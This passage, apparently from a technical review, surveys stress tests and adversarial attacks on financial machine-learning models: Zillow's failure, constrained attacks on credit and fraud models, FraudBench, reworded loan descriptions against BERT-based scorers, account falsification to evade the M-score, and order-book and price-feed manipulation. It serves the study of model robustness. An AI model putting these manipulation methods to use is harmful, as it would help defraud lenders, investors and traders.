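The choice of distance measure also matters. The population stability index (PSI) is different from Jensen–Shannon divergence, although Sudjianto and Zhang describe them as two names for the same measure. For small shifts, Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about an eighth of the PSI, so a bank that applied the customary PSI limit of 0.25 to it would miss most of the shifts the limit is meant to catch. Neither measure reflects how far a value moves once it has changed band, but the Wasserstein distance does.

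Neither the PSI nor the other distances detect a recession that raises risk without changing the inputs. The simulated downturn is therefore the most important part of the resilience tests, provided that validators change the outcomes as well as the inputs.

### Attacks during economic stress

A recession could also make a model easier to manipulate, for example by moving more applicants close to the cutoff. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015. Baviskar used the VIX, an index of expected US stock-market volatility, to select 166,027 "calm" loans (VIX below 15) and 100,976 "stress" loans (VIX above 20). He trained a separate boosted-tree model on each group and attacked 2,000 test loans per model with small, deliberately harmful changes.

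| Effect of the attack | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ROC AUC | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Fall in accuracy | 40.5 points | 38.2 points |
| Rise in expected loss | 212% | 198% |

The main result, in the first row, is that the fall was 1.97 times as large under stress. But accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly less under stress, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

The data have more serious problems. Before the attack, both models had an ROC AUC of 1.0000, while Shoeibi and colleagues obtained about 0.65 on loans from the same lender. The inputs probably included facts recorded after the loan was made, such as payments received, which reveal the outcome. Baviskar instead attributes the perfect score to how easily the inputs separate good loans from bad ones. Some of the reported error rates are also impossible as described. Baviskar reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of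 calm loans missed only 2.9% of defaulters, but 17.4% of calm loans defaulted, so flagging 10% must miss at least 42% of defaulters.

The "stress" was also mild, because the United States was not in recession in either year. The gap could come from the training samples, since the paper reports only one model per group and the models were trained on different numbers of loans. Baviskar mentions consistent results across several runs but does not report how much they varied. The paper calls the ratio of 1.97 a lower bound, which is wrong, because a stronger attack might add more damage to the calm model than to the stress model.

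The study gives reason to repeat attack tests under different economic conditions, but it is not evidence that a recession doubles a model's vulnerability. A better study would attack several retrained models on loans from before and during a real recession, using only information available when borrowers applied.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018. Its programme, Zillow Offers, renovated and resold the homes, so it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. According to Zillow Group's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the company tested its forecasting ability with historical data and "countless simulations", and aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

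The margin was 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021, but by November Zillow expected between −5% and −7% for the fourth quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about 25% of its staff. It wrote down its homes by $304 million and expected a further loss of $240 million to $265 million.

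Zillow blamed its forecasts. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said they had lagged when price growth sped up early in the year. Growth then slowed sharply, and the company found that it had agreed to pay more than it could recover. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told analysts that the company had not even modelled such a market as a possibility.

Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account, which a 2024 court order summarises in an appendix that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. They alleged that managers had raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy more homes, and had cut contractors' pay, which created a backlog of unrenovated homes. Even an extra 7% on every home would explain only about half to two-thirds of the swing in margin, so forecasting errors or other costs must have contributed. Wolfe (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court won't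 hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* that Zillow's lawyers denied fraud. Later that month, the investors' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), announced a $212.5 million settlement, subject to court approval, so the case will probably not establish which account is right.

Another possible cause is adverse selection, which *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* identifies as a central problem for such companies. Owners know about defects that an algorithm cannot detect, and are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. About 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers. If valuation errors have a standard deviation of 5%, and the sellers who accept are the 10% with the most generous offers, the company overpays by an average of 8.8%, even if its valuations of all the homes are right on average. Real sellers would identify generous offers less reliably. Adverse selection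 also existed in the profitable second quarter, so it cannot explain the swing alone, although rising prices may have hidden its effect.

The three test designs would have had different chances of exposing these problems:

- **Scenario test.** A simple slowdown would have been enough. If the model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by 0.5%, a home resold after four months fetches about 4% less than forecast, which is twice the tolerance. If a renovation backlog extends this to eight months, the shortfall is almost 8%. Zillow did run simulations, but their range was too narrow.
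- **Worst-segment test.** This could have revealed adverse selection if Zillow had treated accepted offers as a separate segment. It would probably have missed the slowdown, which affected homes of all kinds and had no close precedent in the programme's short history.
- **Reverse test.** This had the best chance. Starting from a loss of 2%, the tester would have found that a forecasting error of only 2% was enough to cause it. Managers would then have had to explain why they expected to forecast prices that accurately in every market.

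Zillow did something similar afterwards. Barton said that when the company put the new price swings into its business model, the model showed a high likelihood that the whole company would be at risk at some point. The same calculation in 2018 might have stopped the programme from growing so large. But if managers did add up to 7% to the algorithm's offers, a test of the algorithm alone would have missed the increase, so the test should have covered the final offer.

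### Conditions that nobody imagined

Scenario tests are often criticized for covering only what their designers think of. Barton's remark supports this criticism, because no simulation can reveal the effect of a market that its designers consider impossible. Worst-segment and reverse tests depend less on imagination, but people still choose the attributes, the distance and the changes to consider. The three-band lender could run a reverse test, conclude that its high-risk share will never reach 45%, and then fail when a recession pushes the share to that level.

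The objection is weaker as an explanation of Zillow's losses, because a competitor had imagined the slowdown. Redfin began lowering its offers in March 2021 because it expected price growth to slow, according to RealTrends' *Redfin’s Glenn Kelman says they’re not like Zillow* (2021). By June, it was assuming that homes would lose value before it could sell them. Its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price. Redfin sold only 388 homes that quarter, and its chief executive was speaking just after a rival's failure, but its pricing shows that the scenario was conceivable months before Zillow's losses.

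A tester also does not need to foresee the cause of a crisis. A pandemic, a banking panic and a rise in interest rates can all harm a lender by making borrowers default more often, and a home buyer by lowering resale prices or delaying sales. The lender in the running example can add 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.5 to the log-odds and see at what point its losses exceed its capital. This test does not cover a crisis that reverses the ranking of borrowers or cuts off a data feed, but it protects against many events that nobody on the team has thought of.

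## Adversarial examples in credit and transaction records

Someone who alters a record on purpose can choose a change that crosses the lender's cutoff, whereas a recession raises risk without regard to any cutoff. In the running example, an applicant close to the cutoff, with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.32 and 24 months in the job, has a PD of 15.2%, and the lender refuses. If the applicant reports 25 months instead, the PD is 14.9% and the lender approves.

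These numbers do not show whether anyone has attacked the model. If the applicant waited a month before applying, the record is true and the approval is correct, but if the applicant has worked there for 24 months and wrote 25, a false entry has changed the decision. A useful definition of an adversarial example has to separate these cases, which the usual definition from image recognition does not do.

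### Why the image definition fails

An attacker who targets an image model changes the pixels of a photograph slightly, so that the model gives it the wrong label. In symbols, x′ is an adversarial example for the image x if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, y the correct label, ‖x′ − x‖ the distance between the two images and ε a small limit. The limit has two purposes, as Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, explain. It ensures that x′ is still a meaningful picture, and that the correct label stays the same, because people who cannot see the change would label both pictures alike.

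A small distance guarantees neither of these things in a table. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraud detector with two inputs, the payment amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 is perceptible, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. A large change can also be more serious than a small one, since a thief gains more by getting a $2,000 payment past the detector than a $201 one.

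A tiny change can also alter the correct answer. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but makes the applicant a worse risk. A model that then refuses the loan has not made a mistake.

Some researchers still judge attacks partly by how unnoticeable the change is. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measures how close the altered record is to the original, how many fields differ, and how well the record fits the distribution of the data. These measures are relevant where staff inspect records, because an odd combination of income and occupation may make a reviewer suspicious. But the reviewer has no original to compare the record with, and many approved payments are never reviewed. It is simpler to count the risk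 of detection among the attacker's costs.

### Four conditions for tables

For tables, four conditions can replace the distance limit. An altered record is an adversarial example if it obtains a decision that the attacker prefers and meets all of them:

- **Feasibility.** The record obeys every rule that valid records must obey.
- **Mutability.** It differs from the original only in fields that the attacker can change.
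- **Profitability.** The change costs the attacker less than the new decision is worth.
- **Unchanged outcome.** The true outcome is the same as before. In lending, this means that the applicant's real probability of default has not changed.

Researchers have paid uneven attention to these conditions. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered feasibility in some form, 33 restricted the attacker to mutable fields, 28 enforced links between fields, and only six tried to preserve the record's true class.

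### Valid records and mutable fields

Links between fields are the hardest rules to satisfy by accident. The monthly instalment on an ordinary loan follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / [(1 + r)^t − 1]

A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 dollars and leaves the other fields alone, the record is invalid, because the instalment should then be 298.93 dollars. A simple check would reject the record before the model scored it, so a valid attack has to change the amount and the instalment together.

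Categories cause a similar problem. Software often stores a card type using one-hot encoding, which gives each type its own column and puts a 1 in the column for the right type and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images may change these values to 0.7 for Visa and 0.3 for Mastercard, which doesn't correspond to any card type.

Omitting a validity rule lets invalid records count as successful attacks, while enforcing a rule that real records sometimes break can exclude attacks that would work.

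Mutability depends on who supplies the data. A borrower can misstate an income but cannot edit a credit bureau's files. Some fields, such as the ratio of debt payments to income, combine both kinds of data. In the example, the lender may take the applicant's debt payments of 960 from a bureau and the income of 3,000 from the application form. The ratio is then 0.32, but claiming an income of 3,050 lowers it just enough for approval. A tester who treats the ratio as immutable because the debts come from a bureau would miss this manipulation.

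A lender could make its model immune to adversarial examples by removing every mutable field, but this can make the model much less accurate. Kireev and colleagues tried it on two datasets where guessing would have scored about 50%. On IEEE-CIS, a public set of about 590,000 online payments, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, although they treated only three fields as mutable. On a set of home-loan applications, where they treated 28 of 33 fields as mutable, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%.

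### What the attacker pays and gains

Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as the gain from the model's new decision minus the cost of changing the input. The attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches a minimum profit. Costs add up across fields, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. If disguising a payment costs a thief $250, the thief would lose $50 by disguising a $200 payment but make $1,750 by disguising a $2,000 payment, even though a distance limit would treat the two attacks alike.

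The firm needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those who have to pay more.

Costs can include the risk of getting caught, which the firm can influence. Suppose a loan is worth 500 to an applicant who has misstated job tenure, and that getting caught means no loan and a loss of 2,000. If the lender checks 10% of tenures with employers, the lie is worth 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 250 on average. If it checks more than 20%, the applicant loses money on average by lying, so the lender can discourage this attack without changing its model.

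Kireev and colleagues tested attacks on IEEE-CIS in which the attacker could change the card type, the email domain and the device. Given the costs they assumed, successful attacks made an average profit of about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, was the most vulnerable, and close to 100% of attacks on it succeeded. Attacks on a logistic regression succeeded far less often, but that model was only 62% accurate even without an attack.

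The lender's losses also vary between flipped decisions, but a count of flips weights them all equally. In the running example, a default costs the lender 6,000 and a good loan earns about 1,060. The applicant who claims 25 months in the job instead of 24 causes an expected loss of only about 13, because the true PD of 15.2% is so close to the cutoff. An applicant with a ratio of 0.40 and 2 months in the job has a PD of 26.1%, would have to claim 37 months to be approved, and would cause an expected loss of about 785.

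### Real improvement and gaming

Two applicants both start with an income of 3,000, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.32 and 24 months in their job. One pays off a debt that cost 30 a month, while the other writes 25 months on the form instead of 24.

| Applicant | Record submitted | Model's PD | True PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays a debt | 0.31 and 24 months | 14.8% | 14.8% | Approve |
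| Misstates tenure | 0.32 and 25 months | 14.9% | 15.2% | Approve |

Both changes are small, feasible and probably worth making, but only the second applicant has produced an adversarial example. If the lender made its model insensitive to both changes, it would stop rewarding people for reducing their debts.

The table is correct only if paying off debt lowers risk by as much as the formula implies, and it may not. People with low debts may default less often mainly because they are cautious, and repaying one debt in order to qualify does not make an applicant more cautious. The applicant's true PD might then fall only to 15.1%, and the approval would be a slight mistake even though nobody lied. An accurate bureau record also does not establish that the risk has changed. For example, an applicant could clear a credit card with money borrowed from a relative and still owe as much as before.

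In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied changes of this kind, which they call gaming, or gaining an unintended advantage while staying within the rules. Their example is a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because this number predicts success. Parents could respond by filling the attic with unread books.

They model the situation as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then changes the input at some cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so the Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance and makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury's score is the share of cases in which the decision on the changed input is correct for the original input.

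A lender that knows how much gaming costs applicants can allow for it in advance. Suppose each month of overstated tenure costs an applicant 0.1 on this scale. Applicants will then add up to 19 months, which lowers their log-odds by 0.38, and the lender can cancel the effect by lowering its cutoff from 15% to 10.8%. Nobody with a true PD above 15% can now get a loan by overstating tenure, but some creditworthy applicants must also lie to get one. For example, the applicant with a ratio of 0.30 and 24 months in the job has a true PD of 14.4%, but must claim at least 41 months to get a loan.

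Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change depends, as it does here, on the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. They also argued that secrecy is an unreliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn how a classifier works from its decisions.

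Their scoring rule evaluates every decision against the original input, so approving the applicant who repaid a debt would count as an error even though repayment is a real improvement. Kireev and colleagues do not require the true class to stay the same. They treat any feasible change that achieves the attacker's goal within budget as a threat. This makes little difference in fraud detection, since a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever device sends it. In lending, their definition would count debt repayment as an attack, so the fourth condition is necessary there.

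A tester rarely knows the true probability of default for an altered record, but can check whether each field's value could change while the facts stay the same. An applicant can misstate job tenure, for example, without changing how long they have held the job. But an applicant who asks for 9,000 instead of 10,000 receives 9,000, so that change is a request for a smaller loan and misreports nothing.

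### Attacks that obey the rules

Researchers use two main kinds of attack to test models under these rules. A gradient attack calculates how a small change in each input would affect the model's error, shifts the inputs slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. To keep the record valid, it can penalise broken rules or repair the record after each step, for example by recalculating the instalment. It does not work directly on boosted trees because it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs.

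A search attack starts with many variants of a record. It scores them by the model's output and by how badly they break the rules, keeps the best, then combines and randomly alters them to produce the next set. This takes longer, but it works on tree models because it needs only the model's outputs.

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested a real system at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The system decided on overdraft requests using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model had 46 inputs, 16 of which could be changed. It approved safe requests automatically and sent the others to staff, so nobody would review a wrongful approval before it was granted.

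Three existing attacks changed the model's decision in 75%, 17% and 80% of attempts, but none of the altered records was valid. Ghamizi and colleagues then built a search attack that scored each variant on the model's output, the distance from the original record, the size of the overdraft and the violation of rules. They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. For 8.45% of them, it found valid records that the model approved for an overdraft of more than 1,000. The rate was 17.2% when counting approvals for any amount.

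Without distance in the score, the search found no valid records. Staying close to a real record evidently helped the search satisfy the rules, even though a fraudster doesn't need the change to be small. This is a practical reason to keep some measure of distance in a test, without making it part of the definition of an adversarial example.

The bank study also included the amount of money at stake, which Dyrmishi and colleagues describe as rare in this literature. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on successful attacks, the same search failed on 4,000 new requests. This was useful to the bank, but Ghamizi and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack on the retrained model.

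*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) extended this work to other kinds of data with a gradient attack (CPGD) and a new search attack (MoEvA2). It also prepared a version of the Lending Club data for such tests, with 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing.

Simonetto and colleagues then improved the gradient attack. Their version, CAPGD, adjusts its step size according to progress, tries a second starting point and repairs the record as it goes. They combined it with the search attack to form CAA, which runs the slow search only on records where CAPGD has failed. The table shows results for five neural networks on Lending Club data, measured as the percentage of loans warranting refusal that each network still classified correctly.

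| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | Search | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A lender that tested these networks only with CPGD would have concluded that all five were perfectly robust. Only STG held up against the stronger attacks, and a longer search might still defeat it. On a dataset of computer-network traffic, RLN's accuracy was 94% under the standard search, but it fell below 40% when the search ran twice as long and to zero when it ran ten times as long.

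### The FraudBench comparison

FraudBench, the 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, holds the model and attack constant and varies how the test enforces the rules. It covers four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because most fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
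| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, consistent account counts, valid loan term |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories and ranges |

The three model families are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and a logistic regression. Zeng and colleagues drew a 10% sample of each dataset, used a fifth of it for testing, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. Their main attack, CAPGD, could change each rescaled input by up to 0.1, which for an amount of money is a tenth of a standard deviation.

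They compared three protocols. The first lets the attack alter records freely, and the second runs the same attack, then discards invalid records. The third enforces the rules during the attack, either by repairs alone or by repairs and a ban on changing immutable fields. Each cell in the next table gives the neural network's PR-AUC, followed by the average number of valid records that changed its prediction ("valid flips").

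| Dataset | Clean PR-AUC | No rules | Filtered afterwards | Repairs | Repairs, mutable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075; 0.0 | 0.433; 0.0 | 0.079; 93.7 | 0.412; 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105; 3.7 | 0.306; 3.7 | 0.105; 2,071.0 | 0.105; 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005; 0.0 | 0.626; 0.0 | 0.440; 17.0 | 0.501; 13.0 |

Filtering makes the network look almost untouched on all three datasets. But it only measures how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to obey them, hence the gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 valid flips on Lending Club data. (On the card payments, which have no rules to enforce, filtering made no difference.)

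The IEEE-CIS results show that feasibility and mutability have to be tested separately. Repairing the categories raised the number of valid flips from 0 to 93.7, and limiting the attacker to mutable fields cut it to 4.3. The network seems to rely mostly on fields that a customer cannot edit in this dataset, while on Lending Club data much of its prediction depends on fields that a borrower can influence.

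Kireev and colleagues found that changing three fields was enough to defeat TabNet on nearly all IEEE-CIS cases. The models differ, but FraudBench's much lower figure of 4.3 probably has more to do with the size of the changes it permits. Changing a card type means moving one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. FraudBench allows a movement of only 0.1, and the repair then restores the original category. Its attacker therefore cannot switch devices or card types, whereas the attacker in the earlier study did. The low figure is evidence of robustness only to small changes in amounts and counts.

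The figure of 2,832.3 also needs qualification, because FraudBench counts any change of prediction as a flip, including one from "will repay" to "will default", which no borrower would want. Ghamizi and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only correctly refused requests. FraudBench also treats the loan amount as mutable, so some flips may come from requests for smaller, safer loans. It tests feasibility and mutability but not the other two conditions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on changes does not represent an attacker's costs.

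PR-AUC does not help to compare the attacks on Lending Club data. With a default rate of 20%, random ranking scores about 0.20, and ranking every defaulter as safer than every good borrower gives the lowest possible score, about 0.11. Three of the protocols reached this minimum, so PR-AUC could not show any difference between them.

### Defences and model rankings in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training and clipping as defences for the neural network. Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. They also tested the ensemble. The table gives PR-AUC under attack. The attacker could change only mutable fields and had to obey the rules, except on the card payments, which had no rules.

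| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with rules, but the improvement was clear only on Lending Club data. On IEEE-CIS, the gain of 0.041 was only slightly larger than the typical variation between seeds. Training and testing also used the same attack at the same strength.

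Clipping never helped, and it made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely turns an ordinary value into an extreme one, so clipping leaves most such changes in place. It may also discard useful information about unusually large payments.

The ensemble did best on the card payments, but this is weak evidence. A fifth of a 10% sample is about 5,700 payments, with only about ten frauds, so the ranking of one or two frauds can noticeably change the result. On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble's PR-AUC of 0.030 was slightly worse than random ranking. Averaging several models can make decisions more stable under retraining, but these results don't suggest that it also protects against manipulation.

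Zeng and colleagues compared all three model families using Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores, so it also works on XGBoost.

| Dataset | Best model with no rules | Best model after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | XGBoost (0.774) | XGBoost (0.774) |
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network (0.109) | XGBoost (0.548) |
| Lending Club | XGBoost (0.179) | Ensemble (0.367) |
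| Sparkov | XGBoost (0.109) | XGBoost (0.678) |

After filtering, the best model changed on two datasets, and the other two models swapped places on Sparkov. Filtering hides nearly all of the attack's effect on the neural network, so the right-hand column probably shows mainly which model performs best without an attack. On Lending Club data, the ensemble led XGBoost by only 0.007 after filtering. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced, so their results do not show which model a lender should choose against a realistic attacker.

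### Two warning signs in the results

One result in FraudBench suggests that Square Attack was far from the strongest possible attack on XGBoost. On the card payments, the model's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, even though HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions. Random ranking would also achieve about 0.002, because 0.17% of the payments were fraudulent.

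Square Attack changed an average of only 0.7 predictions in this test, possibly because small random changes often leave the score of boosted trees exactly as it was. HopSkipJump may also have made larger changes, since its usual form has no fixed limit on their size and Zeng and colleagues do not report one. On Lending Club data the two attacks gave similar results, 0.179 and 0.185, although HopSkipJump ran with only one seed. A tester would have to run both attacks with the same limit, and on many more than ten frauds, to explain the card payment results, so the 0.774 figure does not yet show that XGBoost is robust.

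The other warning sign is that a more restricted attacker succeeded more often on Lending Club data. With repairs alone, the attack produced 2,071.0 valid flips. When it was also restricted to mutable fields, it produced 2,832.3. The best possible attack would do at least as well without that restriction, because an attacker who can change every field can choose to change only the mutable ones. The less restricted attack must therefore have missed at least 761 valid flips.

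Judging by the paper's other figures, this is probably because letting the attack change more fields made more of the records invalid but hardly affected how often the prediction changed. With repairs alone, 73.2% of all flips were valid, which implies about 2,829 flips in total, almost the same number as in the restricted attack. The repair recalculated the instalment but did not correct other fields, such as the number of open accounts, which cannot exceed the total number of accounts. Freezing those fields prevented the attack from breaking their rules.

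All the counts in FraudBench are therefore lower bounds, including the reassuring 4.3 on IEEE-CIS. Testers can easily prevent this kind of reversal by running the restricted attack first, also counting its valid flips as successes for the less restricted attacker, and then searching for more.

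## Manipulated text, company accounts and market data

A program can check changes to a loan record against rules such as the formula linking the instalment to the loan amount. Free text has no such rules, so a tester needs another way to decide which changes preserve the facts.

Suppose the lender in the running example adds a model that reads each applicant's reason for borrowing. The applicant with a PD of 14.4% writes "I want to consolidate my debts", and the lender approves. If rewording this as "I would like to combine my debts into one loan" adds 0.05 to the log-odds, the PD rises to 15.1% and the lender refuses. The two sentences mean the same, so the model should not treat them differently. "I need to consolidate my debts" is harder to judge, because people who write "need" may be under more pressure. But if one applicant drafts both versions, the risk is the same whichever one the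 lender reads. As with tables, the useful check is whether the text could change while the facts stay the same.

| Input | What stays the same | Who can write to it | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan description | The borrower's circumstances | The borrower | The lender, or a borrower whose honest wording scores badly |
| Company accounts | The company's real finances | The company, subject to audit | Investors and lenders |
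| Order book | The value of the shares | Anyone who trades | Traders whose models read it |
| Price feed | The price on the exchange | The broker or data supplier, or a hacker | Traders who rely on that feed |
| News and posts | The events themselves | Anyone who can publish | Investors whose systems read them |

An attacker can change the meaning of a text as well as its wording. For example, an attacker might falsely report that a chief executive has resigned when nothing at the company has changed. A trading model can interpret this report correctly and still make a bad trade, because it cannot detect that the report is false. Better interpretation of text would fix a model that reacts to neutral rewording, but it would not prevent this error.

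### Loan descriptions

Traditional credit scoring ignores what borrowers write about themselves. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) used BERT, an early transformer model, to turn loan descriptions into a risk indicator. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (2026), Schwab and Kriebel tested such models on data from peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals fund loans through an online platform. They found that small, neutral changes in wording could substantially alter the models' output.

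Such changes matter even if the lender still approves the loan, because the PD also affects the interest rate. For the example applicant, a rewording that lowered the PD from 14.4% to 12% would reduce the calculated expected loss from 864 to 720, so the lender would charge about 144 too little. A borrower whose wording raised the PD would pay too much. In their economic analysis, Schwab and Kriebel found that more robust models reduced mispricing and left both lenders and borrowers better off.

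They tested two defences. Adversarial training made the models more robust without harming their predictions. Topic modelling, which reduces a description to the themes it covers, gave a more stable and interpretable representation of what borrowers had written. Rewording usually leaves the themes unchanged, but a model given only themes loses any real information in the wording.

Borrowers can make their descriptions less useful without trying to deceive anyone. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* studied applications on a large online credit platform and found that rewriting them with ChatGPT improved their perceived quality. But the rewritten texts revealed less about the borrowers, probably because they were more alike, and more credit went to the wrong people. Lenders could limit the damage by relying more on hard information. A test with neutral rewordings would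 not detect this problem, because it measures sensitivity to wording rather than how much information the text contains.

### Company accounts

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) studied how a company in financial trouble could falsify its annual report to attract investors without alerting regulators. Investors look at earnings per share. Regulators and analysts can use the M-score, a published fraud model that combines eight accounting ratios, where a score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The company knows both formulas and wants to raise its earnings per share while lowering its M-score. This is difficult because changes that raise earnings usually raise the M-score too.

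Two accountants and a lawyer helped make the threat model realistic. The altered accounts still had to balance, and no basic item could change by more than a set limit. The data covered 402 US companies with confirmed fraud.

A search designed for conflicting goals met both of them in 49% of cases with a limit of 5%, 66% with a limit of 20% and 64% with a limit of 40%. Standard searches never exceeded 13%. As in FraudBench, an attacker with more freedom did worse, so the percentages are only lower bounds. They are also shares of 979 company-years, so they do not show what share of companies could do this.

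In other respects the results look more alarming than they are. A case counted as a success if earnings rose and the M-score fell by any amount. With the 40% limit, the M-score fell by about 15.5% on average, which would take a company from −1.5 to about −1.75, still in the suspicious range. The paper also reports that companies could inflate earnings by 100% to 200%, but it measures the change relative to the average size of the old and new figures. This measure cannot exceed 200%, and it reaches 200% whenever a loss becomes a profit, even if the change is from a loss of one dollar a share to a profit of one cent. The average change in earnings was between 33% and 58%, depending on the limit.

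A second fraud model did not help much if the company knew about it. When Raff and colleagues added another published score as a third goal, the search met all three goals in 43% to 63% of company-years.

The researchers published the method because they concluded that the benefit of encouraging research and remedies outweighed the risk of misuse. They argue that the method does not help a company get past its auditors and that journalists and investor meetings can also expose fraud. They also think few finance officers have the skills to use it. They hope regulators will use such results to decide which companies to examine first. The researchers altered past reports on a computer, so the experiment does not show whether an auditor would have accepted the altered versions.

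### Early attacks on trading models

An order book lists the waiting offers to buy and sell a share. Anyone can add to it by placing an order, and trading models use the updated book within moments. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on Nasdaq order books from 2019 to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

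Orders chosen to mislead the models reduced their accuracy on Ford and General Electric shares by 15 to 29 percentage points. Random orders worth over $2 million reduced it by less than 4 points. The misleading orders required $10,000 to $35,000 of capital on average and cost the attacker less than $1, excluding fees. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares were expensive and traded less, which made small adjustments to the order book impossible.

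In this first test, the attacker knew the model and could see the whole minute of data in advance, including orders nobody had placed yet. In a more realistic test on Ford shares, the attacker prepared a single pattern of orders beforehand, usually using a different model from the victim's. The attack succeeded in 10% to 40% of the cases the victim would otherwise have classified correctly. Goldblum and colleagues noticed that some of these patterns resembled spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand and often means to cancel them. Spoofing is illegal in the United States. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, also found that such attacks could harm some traders, but used an artificial market.

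An attacker who controls the price feed can manipulate a model's predictions without trading. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) assumed that a broker was dishonest or that a hacker had broken into the data stream. They changed prices by about 0.02%, and three neural networks then predicted a rise in over 90% of cases, although prices had risen in only half. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference to the predictions.

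When altered data made up 40% of the retraining set, adversarial training lowered the share of predicted rises to about 70%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data from almost 70% to just under 60%. The model needs to beat 50%, so it lost about half its advantage. Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing prices from several brokers instead, although this costs more and can produce false alarms when the feeds are slightly out of sync.

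In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked models that predict share prices partly from Twitter posts. They added a copy of a genuine post with one word replaced. This reversed 12% to 20% of correct predictions, compared with 4.5% to 12% for a random replacement. In a two-year simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 ended with about $4,300 under attack and $7,500 without it.

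The replacements were supposed to preserve the meaning but did not always do so. In the paper's example, details of a company's plans that were to be "filled in" on Tuesday became details to be "exercised in". The program had chosen a word that is statistically similar to "filled" but does not fit the sentence.

### Trading systems built on language models

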